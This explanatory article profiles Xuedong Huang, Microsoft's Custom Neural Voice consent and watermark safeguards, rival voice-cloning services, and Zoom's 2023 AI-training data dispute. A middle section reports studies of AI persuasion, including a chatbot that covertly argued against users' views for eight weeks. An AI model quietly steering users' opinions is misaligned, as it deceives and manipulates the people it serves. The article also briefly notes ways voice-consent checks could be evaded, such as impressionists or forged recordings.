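# Xuedong Huang on responsible AI, synthetic voice and deepfakes

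## Who Xuedong Huang is and what he says worries him about AI

Xuedong Huang, who also goes by X.D. or XD, is a computer scientist who works on speech technology, which is software that turns speech into text, translates it or produces it. He founded Microsoft's speech group in 1993 and rose to chief technology officer of Azure AI, the arm of Microsoft's cloud business that supplies AI services to other companies. Since 2023 he has been chief technology officer of Zoom, the video-meeting company. Both companies have offered tools that can reproduce a person's voice or likeness.

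A synthetic voice is speech that a computer produces from text. It may imitate a real person or, like a satnav's voice, belong to nobody. A deepfake is AI-made audio, video or imagery that can deceive people by showing a real person saying or doing something they did not. The two only partly overlap. An audiobook app can use a synthetic version of an actor's voice under licence without deceiving anyone, but a caller who uses the same technique to pose as a company's finance director has made a deepfake. A silent fabricated video of a politician is also a deepfake, though it contains no synthetic voice.

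### From speech recognition to Azure and Zoom

Huang became interested in speech as a graduate student at Tsinghua University in Beijing because Chinese was hard to type on a keyboard built for Western characters, he said in a 2017 interview with ACM, the computing society. He took his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1989 and joined the faculty of Carnegie Mellon University the next year, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' profile *Xuedong Huang*. Microsoft then hired him to start its speech group, which built a programming interface that let Windows 95 developers add speech to their software. After 2004 he worked on other projects, including the Bing search engine, and around 2016 he returned to run speech and translation together. He later became chief technology officer of Azure AI, and during that time Microsoft released Custom Neural Voice, a service that builds a synthetic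 voice from recordings of a particular speaker.

Huang's reputation owes a good deal to a series of results that Microsoft called "human parity". The phrase can easily be read as claiming more than the results show, since each compares a system with people on one fixed test. In 2016 the test was to transcribe Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between two speakers. Microsoft's system got 5.8% of it wrong, Huang told ACM, and IBM reached 5.5% about six months later. In 2017 Microsoft chose a harder comparison, with a group of people transcribing the same recordings instead of one person. A 2018 result was for translating Chinese news into English one sentence at a time. Huang has acknowledged that this condition took away part of people's advantage, because they translate better when they can see the whole paragraph. Later results covered answering a series of linked questions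 about a passage and, in 2020, captioning images.

None of this produced a machine that understands conversation as a person does, and Huang did not say it had. He distinguished "perceptive" intelligence (hearing, seeing) from "cognitive" intelligence (reasoning, learning, acquiring knowledge). He considered most of the field's successes up to then perceptive and placed translation somewhere between the two.

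### The worry he described in 2019

His fullest known statement on risk comes from the 15 May 2019 episode of the podcast of Microsoft Research, his employer's research arm. The host, Gretchen Huizinga, asked whether anything about machines that listen, speak, translate and answer questions kept him up at night. He said yes, absolutely, because people may come to depend on AI too much. He argued that AI will never be perfect and will have its own biases, so people who rely on it will absorb those biases without noticing, which he called "unconscious influence". He said anyone who relies on a human assistant knows how much that assistant can shift their opinions and even their agenda, and that AI would one day play the same part.

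He said this was the problem to expect if everything went well. The danger he had in mind grows as the product improves, since an assistant that nobody trusts is unlikely to bias anyone. It can also arise without anyone intending harm, because a user who knows the assistant is a machine and has chosen to use it can still rely on it too much.

Impersonation works differently. The victim mistakes a machine's output for a particular person, someone usually intends the deception, and a single phone call may be enough. The defences differ too, because a notice that a voice is synthetic may save someone from a fake finance director, but the user of an AI assistant already knows the voice is synthetic. Huang's answer dealt only with the assistant. Earlier in the interview he had listed natural-sounding synthetic speech among the things his group worked on, but he did not connect it with fraud or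 imitation. Huizinga gave him something of an opening when she asked how his designs accounted for people's habit of attributing human qualities to things that are not human. He replied in general terms that enough responsible people were working on AI, and that there was time to make sure it would serve mankind and not destroy it.

His short-term worry was almost the opposite, that AI was "not good enough". He cited Bill Gates's saying that people overestimate what they can do in the short term and underestimate the effect in the long term, and he was firm that AI's long-term effect should not be underestimated. He said he did not know when machines would reason at a human level and that it could take fifty years, but he thought it would happen. By late 2026, a little over seven years later, AI models had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

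That weakens Huang's reassurance more than his worry. He told ACM in 2017 that breakthroughs in perception would come before breakthroughs in reasoning, and he was right about the order. But he was calm about the long term partly because he expected there to be plenty of time. If the assistant he described already exists, the responsible people he was counting on have had far less time than his longest estimate allowed.

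### How well the worry has held up

An AI can change people's minds by talking to them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy questions. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, and the researchers measured every effect against that group.

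Among the human persuaders, ordinary people recruited online moved opinion by 4.7 percentage points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers from a separate persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and doing about eight hours of paid research, but the AI systems still beat them by 4.6 points. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI, a version of Anthropic's Claude, raised it by 21.3 pence.

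Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over specially coached debaters disappeared. Across groups of persuaders, a conversation's effect correlated closely with its number of checkable claims and less closely with its number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

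This last result matters more to Huang's argument than the contest with the debaters. He assumed that AI would always have flaws and that the people relying on it would fail to catch them, and people did fail to here. The rest of the experiment is less like his scenario. Most participants had several conversations, but each was a short paid exchange with a stranger or an AI that was plainly arguing a case, so the experiment didn't test long dependence or hidden influence. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

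It is not obvious that the same advantage would carry over to speech, Huang's own subject. No voice assistant can deliver 294 words in a second, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open how humans and AI would compare when both speak aloud. Still, there is some evidence that spoken conversation with an AI affects people's opinions. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) tested voice conversations of several turns, and every version of the AI moved participants' opinions relative to a control group. One version had no instruction to persuade, and its effect was stronger among people who initially disagreed with it. That version is closer to the biased assistant of 2019, which influences its user without being asked to. However, the researchers measured the effects after a conversation, not after months of use.

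The best test of his actual fear found evidence against it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group had an ordinary chatbot. The third had the ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely answers spread), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those figures correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

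The influence that people could see was about ten times as strong as the influence they could not. This seriously weakens the "unconscious" part of Huang's worry, and it comes from a study in which people used an assistant regularly over weeks. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument.

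But the result has limits. The experiment covered one policy, on a subject users seldom raise, so the chatbot had few chances to persuade them. The chatbot also argued against what people already thought, when they should be most resistant. An assistant that flatters its user's leanings, or decides which of their problems look urgent, might meet much less resistance. Huang spoke of an assistant changing a person's agenda as well as their opinions, and this experiment tested only opinions. It also lasted only eight weeks, while people come to depend on an assistant over years. A shift of one point would matter more if a widely used assistant pushed everybody the same way.

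Other writers have noticed the same gap between experiments and ordinary life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible outside the laboratory, and that there is no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deceit to bypass their judgement. Huang's assistant fits neither description well, because it need not deceive its user but never gives them a reason to inspect. Hackenburg and colleagues studied open argument, and strong results there do not establish that this quieter kind of influence works. Dependence, the first step in Huang's reasoning, remains the least tested part of it.

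### What he has said since

In public, Huang has since talked much more about accuracy and human judgement than about bias. His appearances in 2021 were mostly about progress. MIT Technology Review's *Creating Cognitive AI* (2021), a session at its EmTech Digital conference that March, was billed as an update from him on machines that see, hear and understand people. When asked how his work affects society in a written interview that year, the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Industry Leaders in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, he talked about preserving dying languages, live translation for the European Parliament and an app that describes surroundings to people with impaired vision, but raised no risks.

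At Zoom he has gone further and recommended relying on AI a fair amount. In *Zoom CTO*, an interview from 2025 or later, he told FutureCIO that companies hold themselves back by worrying too much about giving AI their data, although he added that they must secure it properly. He keeps a daily diary in AI Companion, Zoom's assistant, recording what he noticed in meetings and how the day went, and he asks it how to present and lead better. This closely resembles the 2019 assistant that had the power to change its user's agenda. His safeguard is to keep a human in control, because AI still makes things up and employees need critical thinking to tell good output from gibberish. That may well work against invented facts, but it is a weaker protection against an influence that, by his own earlier account, people do not notice.

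*XD Huang, CTO at Zoom* (2026), an episode of the podcast AI and the Future of Work recorded that year at HumanX, an AI industry conference, also presents him as believing that taste and judgement still belong to people. His talk at the conference's Amsterdam edition in September was about the business of running AI as prices and models change. HumanX's *Xuedong Huang* (2026) lists its title as "How to scale AI in a market that won't sit still".

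That month Huang (2026) also published *Building AI That Customers Can Trust, Use, and Scale*, a post on Zoom's website about what he thinks makes AI trustworthy. He puts accuracy first because a mistake in a transcript carries into everything built on it. A summary may read well but be false, and an AI agent may act on the error. He reports that Zoom's transcription service had a word error rate of 5.72% on recordings of people with disabilities and speech patterns that older systems handled badly, against 11.99% for the next best system tested. He cautions that this was Zoom's internal comparison, not an independent certification. He writes that trust also requires privacy, security, transparency, safeguards, and human judgement where the stakes call for it.

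This is his short-term worry of 2019, that AI is not good enough, turned into a principle for selling a product. In these later English-language statements, he neither returns to his long-term worry about unconscious influence nor withdraws it. That is weak evidence that he changed his mind, because in 2019 an interviewer asked him directly what could go wrong, while a company post and a conference talk about prices have other purposes. He comes closest to the old concern in the post's list of problems that the field has yet to solve. Alongside rare languages and noisy rooms, he includes teaching a system to recognise when it should defer to a person instead of answering.

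## Custom Neural Voice: how Microsoft limited who could copy a voice

In 2019 Huang worried about people trusting an assistant too much. Custom Neural Voice, Microsoft's voice-copying service, raised the other danger, impersonation. Microsoft had offered a preview since September 2019 and launched the full service in February 2021. From the launch, Microsoft sold it under "limited access", a rule that customers must apply, state what the voice is for and get approval before using it. Microsoft's launch article, *Are you talking to me?*, calls the service "generally available" but explains that this meant ready for production, not open to the general public.

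### From text to a particular person's voice

*Build a natural custom voice for your brand* (Liao, 2021) describes three components that work in sequence. A text analyser turns text into phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another ("bat" and "pat" differ by one). A neural network called the acoustic model then predicts how those phonemes should sound, including their timbre, speed, intonation and stress. Finally, another neural network, the vocoder, converts the predictions into sound waves. The acoustic model produces most of what makes the voice recognisable as one person's.

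Huang discussed this at the launch, saying the breakthrough was the efficient use of deep learning to get pronunciation and prosody right. He described prosody as the tone and duration of each phoneme. Poor prosody makes a voice sound robotic, so this advance makes audiobooks more pleasant to listen to and fake phone calls harder to detect.

Older systems needed 10,000 recorded lines or more to sound fluent. Custom Neural Voice started with a base model that had already learned general patterns of speech from many speakers, so new recordings only had to teach it what was distinctive about one voice. According to Liao, preparing the recordings took a tenth of the effort it had before. A voice actor recorded about 2,000 phrases and lines for the Bugs Bunny who greeted visitors to an AT&T shop in Dallas. In its current documentation, Microsoft equates 2,000 utterances with about three hours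 of speech. At that rate, 10,000 lines would take about fifteen hours.

This made misuse easier. Few people would record fifteen hours of steady, clean speech without knowing what it was for, but many audiobooks are longer than three hours. Somebody could collect that much of an author's or broadcaster's speech without asking. Private people were still fairly safe in 2021, because a good copy needed studio-quality recordings with consistent volume, pace and pitch, and a handful of phone videos would not have been enough.

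### One customer's route through the safeguards

A publisher might want a synthetic version of an author's voice to read her book, a use Microsoft mentioned at the launch. The publisher must first fill in a form, and Microsoft reviews the proposed use. This shuts out anonymous fraudsters who want to imitate, say, a finance director, and it leaves a record of who is making which voice. Even a trial needs approval. In a post for customers planning a voice, Microsoft gives an example of the risk: a prominent person's voice is built only as a proof of concept, and someone then uses it to make false statements. But the review relies on what applicants tell Microsoft and takes place before the voice exists, so a publisher with approval for one audiobook could later have the voice read an advertisement.

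The publisher also needs explicit written permission from the author, whom Microsoft calls the "voice talent." This bars a company that already holds hours of a narrator's old recordings from building a voice from them without asking. It offers less protection to a narrator who signs away too much because she needs the work. In guidance from July 2025, Microsoft required the agreement to address how long the customer may use the voice, for what purposes and with what limits on content. Microsoft also wrote that voice talent "should" have control over the voice and receive payment, but did not require either.

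A signature is easy to forge, so the speaker must also read a set sentence aloud as part of the recording script. She gives her name and the company's, and states that she is aware the company will use recordings of her voice to create and use a synthetic version of it. She states only that she is aware of this use, not that she agrees to it, so her consent still depends on the written permission.

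Before training can begin, speaker verification software compares that sentence with the rest of the recordings and judges whether they come from the same person. This blocks anyone from pairing a willing stranger's statement with recordings of the real target. However, the check only shows that the two sets of audio match. A gifted impressionist could pass by reading both the sentence and the script in a film star's voice. In principle, someone could also pass by forging both with another company's software. Liao gives no error rate for the check, so it is hard to know how often it fails in more ordinary cases.

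The publisher must also follow a code of conduct. *Digital speech gets neural overhaul* (Wright, 2021), published within days of the launch, quoted its rule that customers may not simulate the voice of a politician or government official, "even with their consent". The permission, the spoken sentence and the voice match all protect the speaker, but this rule protects listeners, because a politician can consent to a recording that misleads voters. Microsoft approves the service for people with speech impairments, yet the rule as worded would prevent an elected official who lost her speech from using it.

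By April 2024, Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech* also banned using the service to impersonate anyone without permission, make unsolicited phone calls, or lend credibility to financial, health, legal, political or spiritual content. Microsoft removes access from customers who break its terms, but it can do so only after someone notices the violation.

Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI for Azure's Cognitive Services, said at the launch that customers had to disclose that a voice was synthetic where context did not make this obvious, and to do so in a way "perceivable by users and not buried in terms". Listeners know that Bugs Bunny is artificial, but they could mistake an author's synthetic voice for the author reading her own book. A spoken notice at the start would prevent most honest misunderstandings. But anyone can cut thirty seconds from the middle of the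 book and post the clip without the notice.

A watermark is a signal hidden in the audio for software to find, and it stays in the clip. In February 2021, Bird mentioned it only as a plan. *Introducing the watermark algorithm for synthetic voice identification* (Cui, He and Zhao, 2022) presented a working version in April 2022, which Microsoft would add to a custom voice on request. A good watermark has to be inaudible, carry enough information and survive changes to the audio, but improving one of these with any single method weakens the others. Cui and colleagues therefore combined methods, each in its own frequency band. One of them spreads a narrow signal across a wide range of frequencies, which makes it hard to destroy. A 96-bit secret key sets the details, and the detector needs the same key to find the mark. Each second of audio can carry a 32-bit message that identifies the voice.

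The detector found the watermark in more than 99.9% of unaltered audio, 96.7% of audio with added background music, and 95.3% of audio played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded. Those are good results for ordinary changes to audio. Cui and colleagues do not report how often the detector finds a watermark that isn't there, or how well the watermark survives deliberate attempts to remove it. It would also have done little for a person taking a fraudulent phone call, who would have had no detector and no reason to use one. Because customers had to ask for the watermark, a clip without one could still have come from Microsoft.

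### Who spoke for the policy

In the launch article, Huang is quoted only on how the voice works. Bird explained the disclosure rule and said Microsoft wanted to show that such technology could do good without causing harm. Eric Boyd, the corporate vice president in charge of the Azure AI platform, said the company had run studies and talked to the voice-acting industry and to ethicists before writing its guidelines, and that the technology's creators were obliged to make sure people used it responsibly. Li Jiang of the speech team discussed deepfakes and the review of customers in a podcast interview, TWIML's *Advances at Microsoft Speech with Li Jiang*.

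There is no known public statement by Huang on the access policy. According to the IEEE Signal Processing Society, he was responsible for Azure AI's engineering and research at the time. Because checks such as speaker verification involve engineering as well as policy, he almost certainly knew about the limits. It is unknown whether he proposed them, argued for them or would have preferred looser ones. Microsoft (2022) attributed the design to its responsible AI programme, particularly its required review of sensitive uses, which suggests that the decision was the company's more than one executive's.

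### Whether one company's limits are worth having

A fraudster whom Microsoft turns away can go elsewhere. VentureBeat reported that Google and Amazon were already selling rival synthetic voices when the service launched. *Microsoft's Voice Mimicking Achievement Takes Natural Language Generation to New Levels* (Bhattacharyya, 2021) credited Microsoft with thinking about the consequences but argued that the technology made a wider discussion of responsible AI urgent. The supply of synthetic voice tools has grown a great deal since. By October 2025, a few seconds of recorded speech were enough to make anyone's voice say almost anything, according to Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025). Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared AI models, proposed putting a "voice consent gate" in front of such tools and published sample code for it, but someone running an open model on their own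 computer can leave the gate out.

The objection holds for determined criminals but is much weaker for businesses. A studio hoping to reuse an actor's old recordings, or an advertiser hoping to use a celebrity's voice, generally wants a dependable supplier and a proper contract, and a supplier can refuse. Actors probably have as much to fear from such customers as from fraudsters. Limits on the best commercial tools may also leave criminals with worse ones, although that benefit shrinks as free tools improve. A large company that runs a spoken consent check at scale also makes it harder for its competitors to call the idea impractical. OpenAI and xAI now use a form of this check, though they may well have developed it independently.

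### The Responsible AI Standard

The policy did spread within Microsoft. In June 2022 the company published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for building AI systems. The Standard breaks broad principles such as accountability into goals, sets requirements for each goal, and lists tools that help teams meet them. Microsoft presented Custom Neural Voice as one of the products it had learned from. It then announced similar controls for face recognition, including restricted access, a list of acceptable uses and technical checks inside the service. Under Microsoft's limited access rules, anyone already using Custom Neural Voice on 21 June 2022 had until 30 June 2023 to register a use and get it approved.

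Another lesson behind the Standard came from speech recognition, Huang's original field. A March 2020 academic study found that speech-to-text systems across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for members of some Black and African American communities as for white users. Microsoft admitted that its testing before release had not properly accounted for the variety in people's speech. It brought in a sociolinguist and set out to collect more data. Restricting access would not have fixed this fault, which harmed people using the product as Microsoft intended.

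### After Huang left: from hours of speech to seconds

Huang moved to Zoom in 2023, and Microsoft made the later changes without him. The biggest came that November with personal voice, a feature that copies a voice from one minute of speech. Liao (2023), in *Azure AI Speech launches Personal Voice in preview*, reported that the copy was ready within seconds and could speak 100 languages. Almost anyone who has left a long voicemail or posted a video has recorded a minute of speech, so the amount of audio required no longer protected people from having their voices copied.

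Microsoft's rules made up for some of this. Personal voice adds a watermark automatically, whereas the older service added one only on request. At first Microsoft allowed personal voice only for entertainment dubbing and for apps in which the customer controls what the voice can say and nobody can export the result. If an app lets the public make voices, each user may copy only their own and must record it inside the app, reading a script that changes every time, so an old recording of someone else would not contain the right words.

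By July 2025, the list of uses had grown to include business content such as marketing and internal communications. Microsoft had also made an exception for video translation, in which the service dubs a film or broadcast using copies of the original speakers' voices. These customers don't have to send Microsoft a separate recording of consent, provided they keep sole control of the voices. The exception is understandable, since a video may have dozens of speakers, but it removes the spoken check when voices are copied from an existing recording, and Microsoft must rely on the customer to have obtained permission.

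That same month, Li (2025) introduced DragonV2.1, a model that needs between 5 and 90 seconds of audio, in *Personal Voice upgraded to v2.1 in Azure AI Speech*. Some of the trade press linked the model to deepfakes, as in Neowin's headline *Microsoft's new AI voice model could be a deepfake game changer*. Li also reported an improved watermark, which the detector found on average more than 99.7% of the time after various kinds of editing. Earlier in the year, Microsoft had folded its speech rules into a single code for all its AI services. The code keeps the ban on politicians' voices and also forbids customers from looking for marks of AI origin to remove them.

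The newest of these models, MAI-Voice-2, dates from June 2026 and works from 5 to 60 seconds of audio. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) reports a test across 11 languages in which 45.5% of 2,222 responses preferred the model's speech, 44% preferred real recordings and the rest called it a tie. Listeners plainly heard little wrong with the synthetic speech, though their preferences don't show whether they could identify it. Microsoft AI also states there that "no unlicensed voice cloning is possible", which is a stronger claim than its safeguards can support. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026), customers must apply, be approved and upload the speaker's recorded consent. These steps are essentially the same as in 2021, and an impressionist or a forged consent recording could still defeat them in principle.

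Eligibility for Custom Neural Voice is now narrower. In *Custom Avatar*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Amrutha M (2026) asked in May why an application had gone unanswered. A moderator replied that only "managed" customers, those who deal directly with a Microsoft account team, are eligible. They may use the service only for purposes that Microsoft has approved, and Microsoft may ask them to verify their details again. A large company can meet these conditions, but a person who is losing their speech and wants to preserve their voice would have to find an eligible organisation to do it for them.

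### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI at first chose to be stricter than Microsoft. Its Voice Engine, developed in late 2022, could copy a voice from 15 seconds of audio. OpenAI had planned to offer it to as many as 100 developers, but limited the preview to about 10 after hearing from policymakers, educators and others, The Japan Times (2024) reported. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI required consent, disclosure and a watermark. It also barred its partners from letting individual users create their own voices, which was the purpose of Microsoft's personal voice. It urged banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and recommended that any wider release, by anyone, include a "no-go voice list" to detect and block voices too similar to those of prominent people. Such a list might catch an impressionist who gets past speaker verification, and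 it would use software to enforce something like Microsoft's written ban on politicians' voices.

OpenAI has since widened access somewhat. According to its current documentation, it offers voice copies made from recordings to "eligible customers", who must supply a sample and a matching recording in which the speaker reads a fixed phrase that includes the words "I consent".

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a similar service in spring 2026 with far fewer questions. According to the announcement of xAI's *Custom Voices*, a user records about a minute of speech and reads out a phrase, which software checks as they speak, and the system then compares the two recordings to confirm that they come from one person. Customers in the United States, except in Illinois, can make up to 30 voices free of charge, and xAI describes no review of what the voices are for. Social Media Today expected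 some misuse but thought that verification by the big platforms might be the best anyone could hope for.

According to the announcement, nobody can copy a voice from an existing recording. That is hard to reconcile with the developer documentation for xAI's *Custom Voices*, updated in October 2026, which describes a second way to create a voice, open only to enterprise customers, in which the customer's software uploads an audio file. The file is the only required part of the request, and there is no field for a spoken phrase. xAI may vet these customers by other means, but the documented procedure for them includes no equivalent of the sentence that Microsoft has required its voice talent to read aloud since 2021.

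## Customer data at Zoom: what is and is not used to train AI

In 2023 Zoom was criticized for a permission that covered whatever its customers say, show, write or upload, which Zoom calls customer content. This can include medical appointments and lawyers' meetings with clients. The permission was much broader than the consent Microsoft asks of each voice talent, which is for a synthetic copy of their voice.

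### The 2023 dispute

In March 2023 Zoom changed the terms that customers accept when they sign up online. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, later reprinted section 10.4, the clause that caused the trouble. The clause gave Zoom a perpetual licence to use customer content for many purposes, including marketing and "machine learning, artificial intelligence, training, testing". Few people noticed the change for more than four months. Huang joined Zoom in June, after the change.

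On Sunday 6 August, Alex Ivanovs argued on the technology website Stack Diary that Zoom could now train AI on customer content with no way to opt out, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Zoom's Machine Learning Backlash*. He based this on a clause about records of how people use the service, not customer content. But he was right to be alarmed, because section 10.4 listed AI training as a purpose for customer content itself. According to The Record's *Zoom amends terms of service after pushback* (2023), a Harvard anthropologist told her 48,000 Twitter followers that it was time to retire Zoom, and by that evening the company's chief operating officer, Aparna Bawa, was answering angry users on the forum Hacker News.

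The next day, Zoom's chief product officer, Smita Hashim, published a longer answer on the company's website. She wrote that Section 10.4 was meant to let Zoom provide services such as meeting recordings, or scan webinar invitations for spam, without disputes over usage rights. She said Zoom did not use audio, video or chat "for training our models without customer consent", and Zoom added a matching sentence to the terms. According to UC Today's *Zoom Results*, the chief executive, Eric Yuan, wrote on LinkedIn that Zoom would "absolutely never train AI models with customers' content without getting their explicit consent".

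It was still unclear what counted as consent. "Sometimes consent could mean you agree to the Terms of Service," David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law told The Record. Zoom replied that customers chose separately whether to switch on its AI features and whether to share content to improve them. According to ITPro's *Zoom rejects claims AI training policy is mandatory after users vent confusion*, an administrator could later withdraw permission to share content and keep the features.

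On 11 August Zoom removed the exception for consent. It now said it would not use customers' audio, video, chat, screen sharing, attachments or similar content to train its own models or anyone else's. Zoom (2023) attributed the change to feedback in its rewritten post. The change clarified the wording but also altered the policy, because four days earlier customers could still agree to share meetings for training.

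Yuan welcomed Huang on an earnings call ten days later and repeated the promise. Hashim, Bawa and Yuan had publicly explained the August decisions, and there is no known evidence that Huang made or argued for either of them. He had been at Zoom for about two months and may well have been consulted, since the ban limited the data its AI teams could use for training.

### What the promise covers

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it does better on similar material later, and a trained model sometimes repeats pieces of the material it was trained on. Nathalie Maréchal of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, raised this danger with The Record when she asked what would stop a patient's or client's words from resurfacing. To summarise a meeting, by contrast, software feeds the transcript to a model that has already been trained, which produces the summary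 and doesn't change as a result. Zoom has promised not to train on meetings, but it still has to process them to produce summaries.

Processing has its own risks, because it creates a written record where there may have been none. According to ITPro, when Microsoft was planning similar summaries, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that anyone a company discusses in its meetings could use European data protection law to request what the software had written about them.

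The promise does not cover what Zoom calls service generated data, which includes diagnostics, product usage and telemetry (readings that software sends back automatically). Zoom owns this data. Hashim gave the example of the time of day when a region is busiest, which helps the company spread the load across its data centres. The March terms let Zoom use such data for "training and tuning of algorithms and models", as quoted in Futurum Group's *Zoom's Changes Cause Confusion on When Data Is Used To Train AI*. The current terms no longer include that phrase, but the clause that replaced it does not limit training either.

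Even for customer content, Zoom's contractual commitment is a little narrower than its executives suggest. Yuan told investors that "Zoom does not use customer content to train our AI models", according to Statementdog's transcript of the August call. The terms on Zoom's website define customer content as anything that users generate or provide, plus the resulting transcripts and AI outputs, but the ban on training covers only "communications-like" content. A transcript surely qualifies, but it is less clear whether a customer's contact list would.

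Large organisations often negotiate their own contracts, which take precedence over Zoom's online terms, and features still in beta testing come under separate terms. Boise State University's *Zoom is not using your university data to train AI* (2023) told staff and students that the university's contract overrode the new online terms and that the university had no plans to opt in to training. Zoom has made its promise publicly for all customer audio, video and chat, so treating these customers worse would be embarrassing, but their legal protection depends on their own agreements.

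The ban is also written in the present tense, so it does not settle whether Zoom had trained on meetings that customers agreed to share before 11 August 2023. Zoom keeps the right to change its terms. Customers took months to notice the last important change, so a later one could take effect before many of them knew about it.

### A meeting with AI Companion on

Suppose a small architecture firm that signed up online meets a client who joins through a link and has no Zoom account. The firm's administrator has enabled AI Companion. According to Zoom's documentation, administrators can manage the AI features by account, group or user, and hosts and participants then choose whether to use them in each meeting. The architect hosting this one starts a summary, and an indicator shows everyone that AI is on. If the client objects, she can leave or ask him to stop it.

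She stays, and explains that she is getting divorced and wants the house split in two. Zoom transcribes what she says, and a language model summarises it. In August 2023, Zoom used its own models to summarise meetings and OpenAI's to draft chat messages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Zoom clarifies its AI data collection practices* (2023). By May 2024, Huang was naming both OpenAI and Anthropic as suppliers for AI Companion. The client's words may therefore go to a company she has never dealt with.

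When Zoom introduced the feature, it could send the summary to the host alone, to the host and colleagues on the same account, or to everyone invited, including outsiders, according to Grand Valley State University's *Zoom Updates June 2023* (2023). The summary arrived by email and in Zoom's chat service. On the narrower settings, the architects could receive an account of the client's divorce that she never saw.

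Under the terms, the firm, as the customer, still owns the transcript and the summary. Zoom has a perpetual licence to use them for limited purposes, such as running the service, following the customer's instructions, obeying the law and keeping the service secure. The terms' section on data sets no date by which Zoom must delete them. Zoom's promise keeps the client's words out of training data, but does not govern how long the architects keep them or who in the firm reads them.

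### Whose consent counts

In a 2023 analysis for ISACA, Safia Kazi objected that Zoom might show its privacy choices only to account owners, and that people who must use Zoom for work may be unable to refuse. A healthcare provider could have agreed to training on its patients' behalf. Kazi also thought Hashim had confused permission to use AI features with permission for Zoom to train on the results, because the screenshot in Hashim's post showed an administrator switching on the features.

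Zoom replied that customers decide and that participants receive a notice. This answers the complaint that nobody had a choice, but by "customers" Zoom means the people who run the account. The company makes them responsible for getting any legally required consent from others in the meeting.

The ban on training resolved the most serious part of Kazi's objection, since the online terms no longer let an administrator give away other people's conversations as training data. Her objection still applies to processing. A notice is useful to someone who can comfortably leave, such as a salesperson with other prospects, but much less useful to an employee in a meeting with her manager. The Mozilla Foundation (2023) welcomed the stricter wording but said it still had questions about how Zoom and other platforms handle consent.

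### Federated AI and Huang's reasons for it

Zoom uses models from several companies, a strategy it calls federated AI. The name is easy to confuse with federated learning, a technique that trains a shared model while leaving the data on users' own devices. Federated AI does not offer this protection, and it can mean that a meeting's content passes through more companies.

Huang says he "conceived and pushed" Zoom's AI strategy. He told McClure (2024), in *Zoom Leadership*, that the federated approach has open and proprietary models "working together for better results and lower costs". As evidence of quality, Zoom cited an internal blind test from March 2024, in which AI Companion made over 20% fewer errors than GPT-4 in summarising meetings and 60% fewer in identifying next steps. Zoom ran the comparison itself, on tasks it had built its product to do, and the results are now mostly of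 historical interest because much stronger models have replaced GPT-4.

A later result is stronger evidence for combining models. Huang (2025), in *Zoom AI*, reported results on DeepSearchQA, a benchmark of research questions that take many steps to answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 59.4% alone and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 56.6%, but a Zoom system that used both and checked their work scored 76.3%. A similar pairing scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, though single models have since passed that score. These were research results, and Huang cautions that some of the models may still have been in testing for customer use.

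Running two models and checking one against the other can improve quality, but it takes more time and computing than running either alone. Huang recommends it where "reliability and reasoning depth matter more than latency", meaning the delay before a response. Sending easy requests to small, cheap models saves money. In October 2025, Zoom (2025) described a system that does this and keeps a larger model, built on NVIDIA's open Nemotron technology, for complex reasoning.

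Huang connects low cost with fairness. The technology chief of a larger corporation had told him that the company bought AI licences only for its executives because of the price. "This creates more inequality and even resentment," Huang said in a post on Zoom's website. Zoom includes AI Companion at no extra charge for eligible paying customers. Huang added that the product's translation helps people who don't share a language. The argument is reasonable, but Zoom also has a commercial motive. According to Insider Monkey's transcript, Yuan told investors in August 2023 that AI would "make the services more sticky" and that holding prices down builds trust.

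Every outside supplier is another company that could suffer a breach or keep data longer than a customer expects. Zoom's promise not to train on meetings also covers third-party models, but customers have to rely on Zoom to secure this in its supplier contracts. Running more of the work on Zoom's own models reduces the exposure. When Zoom announced the NVIDIA system, though, Huang talked mainly about speed and cost, and his closest reference to privacy was calling the resulting products "security-focused".

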